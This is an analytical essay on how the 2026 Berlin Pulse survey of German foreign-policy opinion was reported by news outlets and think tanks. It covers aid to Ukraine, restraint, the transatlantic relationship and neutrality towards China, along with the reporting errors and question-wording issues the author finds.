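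### From the foundation to the headlines

The survey came out on 24 November 2026, the same day as the Körber-Stiftung's *Berlin Foreign Policy Forum*, a conference of high-ranking politicians and experts. Pew had published its report on the joint survey the day before, with a headline about strains between the United States and Germany. The Körber-Stiftung's online summary also starts with the United States, then covers neutrality between Washington and Beijing, and doesn't mention Ukraine.

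News editors mostly led with Ukraine instead. DW's headline was "Majority of Germans oppose more weapons for Ukraine, poll shows", and its short introduction mentioned neutrality. Deutschlandfunk, the national public radio broadcaster, ran a brief item only on Ukraine, *Deutsche wollen weniger Unterstützung für die Ukraine* (2026). *Umfrage* (2026), from the news agency dpa's financial service, dpa-AFX, led with the growing wish for restraint. Williams's (2026) Reuters report, *Narrow majority of Germans oppose military aid to Ukraine in survey*, described a reversal from a year earlier. The Tagesspiegel article, as translated by ИноСМИ, covers Ukraine, Russia, the German army, the American bases and Israel. It mentions China once, as the most important partner for 4 percent, and doesn't mention neutrality, though the translators may have shortened the text.

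The most likely reason for the focus on Ukraine is that opinion had changed so much. Opposition to military aid rose from 39 to 53 percent in a year, while support fell from 59 to 46 percent. The neutrality figure was higher, but there was no 2025 result to compare it with. The foundation's emphasis evidently did not decide the headlines, unless its press release ordered the findings differently from its website.

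Specialised outlets pick the result that concerns their readers. Israelnetz's *Mehrheit der Deutschen sieht keine besondere Verantwortung für Israels Sicherheit* (2026) leads with the 61 percent who see no special German responsibility for Israel's security. That share was 60 percent in 2025, so the view in the headline had hardly changed.

### What got lost on the way

Deutschlandfunk's headline says Germans want less support for Ukraine, but the figure that fell is for military aid. Someone who opposes sending weapons may still want Germany to pay for Ukrainian hospitals and power stations. The item then presents the 61 percent who think Germany and Europe do too little for peace talks as if this were evidence of falling support. But 46 percent favoured military aid, and the two shares add up to 107 percent, so if all respondents answered both questions, at least 7 percent wanted both military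 aid and more effort for talks.

Other slips were smaller. DW wrote that 65 percent of respondents *fear* further military conflicts around the world, while dpa-AFX wrote that two thirds *expect* more. The Greek broadcaster Skai carried a version of DW's report under the headline "Germans ask for restraint in foreign policy" and said support for restraint had risen 5 percent from the year before. It had risen from 43 to 48 percent, which is five percentage points, or about 12 percent.

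On 27 November the Russian news site Lenta.ru, citing Politico, reported that the poll had taken place that week and that 53 percent of German adults opposed military aid. Forsa had done the interviews in September, and only with eligible voters. A reader who trusted the reported date could easily have attributed the result to an event in November.

The Russian state outlet Vesti reported that 48 percent of respondents disagreed that Ukraine is defending Europe's security, but left out that 50 percent agreed. *Araştırma*, published by Turkey's state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gave both figures. It also reported that 51 percent wanted concrete and decisive countermeasures against hybrid attacks attributed to Russia, such as sabotage or hacking, while 46 percent preferred a more cautious approach. This result does not fit well with the idea that the German public wants to stay out of everything.

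The Russian outlet InoSMI published the Tagesspiegel article twice on 25 November. One headline was about fatigue with Ukraine that could no longer be hidden, and the other put the words "overwhelming majority" right after the growing number of people against aid, who made up 53 percent. According to a footnote to the translation, Russia has declared the Körber-Stiftung an "undesirable" organisation, which bans it from working in the country.

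### Does a majority oppose aid, and is restraint at a high?

Williams's phrase "narrow majority" is accurate. Opponents of military aid led supporters by seven points, which is more than the sampling margin of about five points for a gap between two answers in a poll of this size. The fall in support since 2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

But the majority against military aid is unevenly spread across parties and regions. Support for aid was 67 percent among CDU/CSU supporters, 64 percent among Social Democrats, 73 percent among Greens and 61 percent among the Left's supporters, compared with 11 percent among AfD supporters. Without AfD supporters and people who back a smaller party or none, there would be no majority against aid. Support was also lower in eastern Germany, at 31 percent, than in the west, at 48 percent.

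In another poll from around the same time, the Politbarometer for the broadcaster ZDF, nearly two thirds of respondents favoured military aid to Ukraine, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Politbarometer*. Sampling error can't explain a gap of nearly twenty points between the two polls. Differences in wording might, because people who hesitate when asked whether Germany should provide weapons could still agree that the West should keep helping Ukraine. Earlier questions in an interview can also influence answers. The Berlin Pulse is therefore good evidence that support fell between two Septembers, but weaker evidence that most Germans oppose aid however the question is worded.

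The claim that Germans increasingly want restraint is correct for the past year but misleading over a longer period. Support for restraint was 48 percent in 2026, still below the 52 percent of 2022 and the 54 percent of 2023 reported in Körber-Stiftung's *Umfrage The Berlin Pulse 2023/2024* (2023). Support for stronger engagement has returned to 40 percent, between the 41 percent of 2022 and the 38 percent of 2023. So 2024 and 2025, when more Germans than before wanted their country to do more, may be the unusual years.

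### A transatlantic divorce?

The best-documented use of the survey beyond news reports is an essay by one of its own editors, published in March 2026 in the foreign-policy magazine Internationale Politik Quarterly. *Germans Are Filing for a Transatlantic Divorce* (Lehrer, 2026) argues from the 2025 results that much of the German public had already turned away from the United States, at least under its present leadership. It criticises Chancellor Merz for staying friendly with Trump while Germany still faces American tariffs, and uses the poll to show that voters have turned away faster than their government.

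Lehrer's claim that a solid majority no longer trusts the United States holds up, although the best evidence comes from a different survey. The Berlin Pulse asked about the state of relations and the nuclear umbrella, which are only related to trust. In the eupinions study by Kommer and colleagues, which asked about trust directly, 73 percent of Germans called the United States an untrustworthy partner for Europe in March 2026.

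"Divorce" goes too far, though, because the findings suggest a wish to renegotiate the relationship rather than end it. In the same eupinions survey, 76 percent of Germans agreed that it was time for Europe to go its own way, but 65 percent said NATO membership protects their country against threats to peace. Germans still named the United States most often as the EU's most valuable ally, although the share who did so fell from 54 percent in September 2024 to 31 percent. Another study that autumn, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Transatlantische Partnerschaft* (2026), found support on both sides of the Atlantic for a more independent Europe and for practical cooperation where interests overlap.

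Lehrer's essay also describes some results in terms that differ from the questions respondents were asked. It says 72 percent of Germans support spending 5 percent of GDP on defence. The question in the Körber-Stiftung's illustrated survey was whether a plan to double defence spending over ten years was adequate, and it did not mention 5 percent. Many respondents also overestimated what Germany already spends, so doubling could have meant very different amounts to different people. The essay also reports 56 percent support for sending peacekeepers to Ukraine but omits the question's condition that a ceasefire had been reached.

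Lehrer also thought German reluctance to lead militarily might be weakening, since support for a leadership role had risen from 32 to 38 percent in 2025. The rise did not continue in 2026, when support was 35 percent, though the drop is within the margin of error.

### Think tanks and politicians

Use of the survey by think tanks, ministers and members of the Bundestag is much harder to document. The DGAP brief on 5G relied on a larger European poll, and the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank with offices across Europe, uses its own polls in its arguments about China. No clear case stands out of a minister, a speaker in the Bundestag, or either of the Berlin research institutes SWP and MERICS using a Berlin Pulse figure to defend a position on China or technology.

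The 2026 edition had been out for less than two weeks by early December, so such uses may still come. Politicians attend the forum on the day of publication, but that isn't evidence that anybody based a decision on the results.

### Does neutrality mean a softer China policy?

ECFR's 2026 article *Trust the numbers* argues that the German government need not fear its voters if it takes a harder line on China, because Germans are the most sceptical of China among the 15 European publics in ECFR's poll. Germany had declined to join France, Italy, Spain and other countries in pressing the European Commission for faster trade measures against China. If ECFR is right, the 83 percent who want neutrality between the United States and China would not necessarily welcome a gentler policy towards Beijing.

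The polls differ in almost every respect.

| Poll | Date | Respondents | Subject of the question | German answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Körber-Stiftung | September 2025 | 1,503 eligible voters | China's rising influence | 50% negative, 42% neutral, 7% positive |
| Kommer and colleagues | March 2026 | 18,097 people aged 18 to 69 across the EU | China's influence in global affairs | 74% negative, 26% positive |
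| Körber-Stiftung | September 2026 | 1,501 eligible voters | Germany's place in the rivalry between the United States and China | 83% for neutrality |
| ECFR | Not stated | Public in 15 European countries | What China is to the EU | At least 60% of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats: rival or adversary |

The first two rows show how much the answer options matter. The eupinions results have no neutral category, and the negative share is 24 points higher than in The Berlin Pulse six months earlier. If opinion stayed the same and the two samples were comparable, slightly more than half of The Berlin Pulse's neutral group would have chosen "negative" without a neutral option. Many Germans who seem relaxed about China in one survey would therefore probably seem critical in another without having changed their minds.

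ECFR's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion either. ECFR asked what China is to the EU, and someone can regard China as a rival but oppose tariffs because a German carmaker would lose sales in Shanghai. The 60 percent figure also covers only supporters of the governing parties. ECFR adds that 57 percent of Germans want investment in renewable energy, and recommends supporting European manufacturers of wind turbines and batteries to limit new dependencies on China. This is the closest any of these arguments comes to addressing technological dependence, but the question on renewables didn't mention China or the cost of replacing Chinese suppliers.

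The eupinions study is stronger evidence for a firmer policy because it asked whether people would accept economic harm. Eighty percent of Germans described their country's economic relationship with China as one of dependence. Of these, 80 percent, or about 64 percent of all German respondents, favoured reducing that dependence even if doing so hurt the economy in the short term. Like the Körber-Stiftung's own questions about dependence on China, this question did not specify how large the harm would be.

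China has not gained from falling trust in the United States. Between September 2024 and March 2026, the share of Germans naming the United States as the EU's most valuable ally fell by 23 points, while Britain's share rose from 10 to 24 percent and Canada's from 7 to 15 percent, a combined gain of 22 points. Across the EU, China's share stayed at 9 percent.

The same person can give all these answers. An engineer at a German machine manufacturer, for example, might call relations with the United States bad because she thinks Trump is unreliable. She sees China as a rival because a subsidised Chinese company is undercutting her employer, and she would pay more for European batteries. But she doesn't want Germany to send ships to the Taiwan Strait, or to stop exports to China because Washington demands it. When Forsa asks about the rivalry between the two powers, she chooses neutrality.

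A government that followed her answer would be reluctant to join American export bans, and officials in Washington could reasonably call that soft. But it could still impose European tariffs or keep Chinese suppliers out of German networks for its own reasons. The neutrality result is therefore an argument against adopting American policy towards China, but the government can't use it to decide how strict its own policy should be.

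In a July 2026 poll by the online pollster Civey, a clear majority of Germans favoured stronger economic ties with countries other than China and the United States, according to ntv's *Mehrheit der Deutschen will Wirtschaftsbeziehungen jenseits von China und den USA ausbauen* (2026). A smaller share, nearly half, accepted higher costs for a more economically independent Europe, while a third were sceptical, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Mehrheit wünscht sich weniger Abhängigkeit von China und USA* reports.

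### Objections and replies

One objection to all such readings is that short questions force people to choose between positions they might want to combine. Someone asked to choose between engagement and restraint, for example, may want more diplomacy in Gaza and fewer weapons for Ukraine. Israelnetz reports that in 2026, 77 percent of those who wanted more engagement were thinking mainly of diplomacy, which many supporters of restraint might also accept. The usual reply is that repeated wording makes changes meaningful even when the levels are not, because a question biased towards restraint has the same bias every year. This is a good defence of the series on Ukraine, but it doesn't yet apply to neutrality.

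Another objection is that a September poll reflects the mood of that month. Saxony-Anhalt held a state election on 6 September 2026, and Berlin and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania held theirs on 20 September, according to Deutschlandfunk. Campaign arguments over weapons for Ukraine could have affected some answers. Polling every September at least avoids comparing spring answers with autumn ones, and in 2024 the foundation added a second poll after events in November made the first out of date. Still, two yearly polls can't show whether support for Ukraine aid fell gradually or all at once.

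The sponsor also decides which results to stress, sometimes inconsistently. In 2025 the Körber-Stiftung's German press release used the heading "Worry about dependence on China" for a paragraph with figures on China's influence, the economic threat and military aid to Taiwan, but none on dependence. The English chart has the heading "Softening stance on China". A journalist could have reported growing alarm or growing ease, depending on which text they used. The English web summary, Körber-Stiftung's *The Berlin Pulse 2025/26* (2025), leaves out China.

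The best answer to this objection is that readers can check the foundation's summaries against its published charts and, for 2025, Forsa's detailed tables. The 2025/26 foreword contains a small error about Israel that could change a news story. It gives the share who see a special German responsibility as 35 percent, but the chart shows 38. The 2026 figure is 36 percent, which is a slight rise from the foreword's number but a slight fall from the chart's. Both changes are within the margin of error, so the correct report is that opinion stayed about the same.
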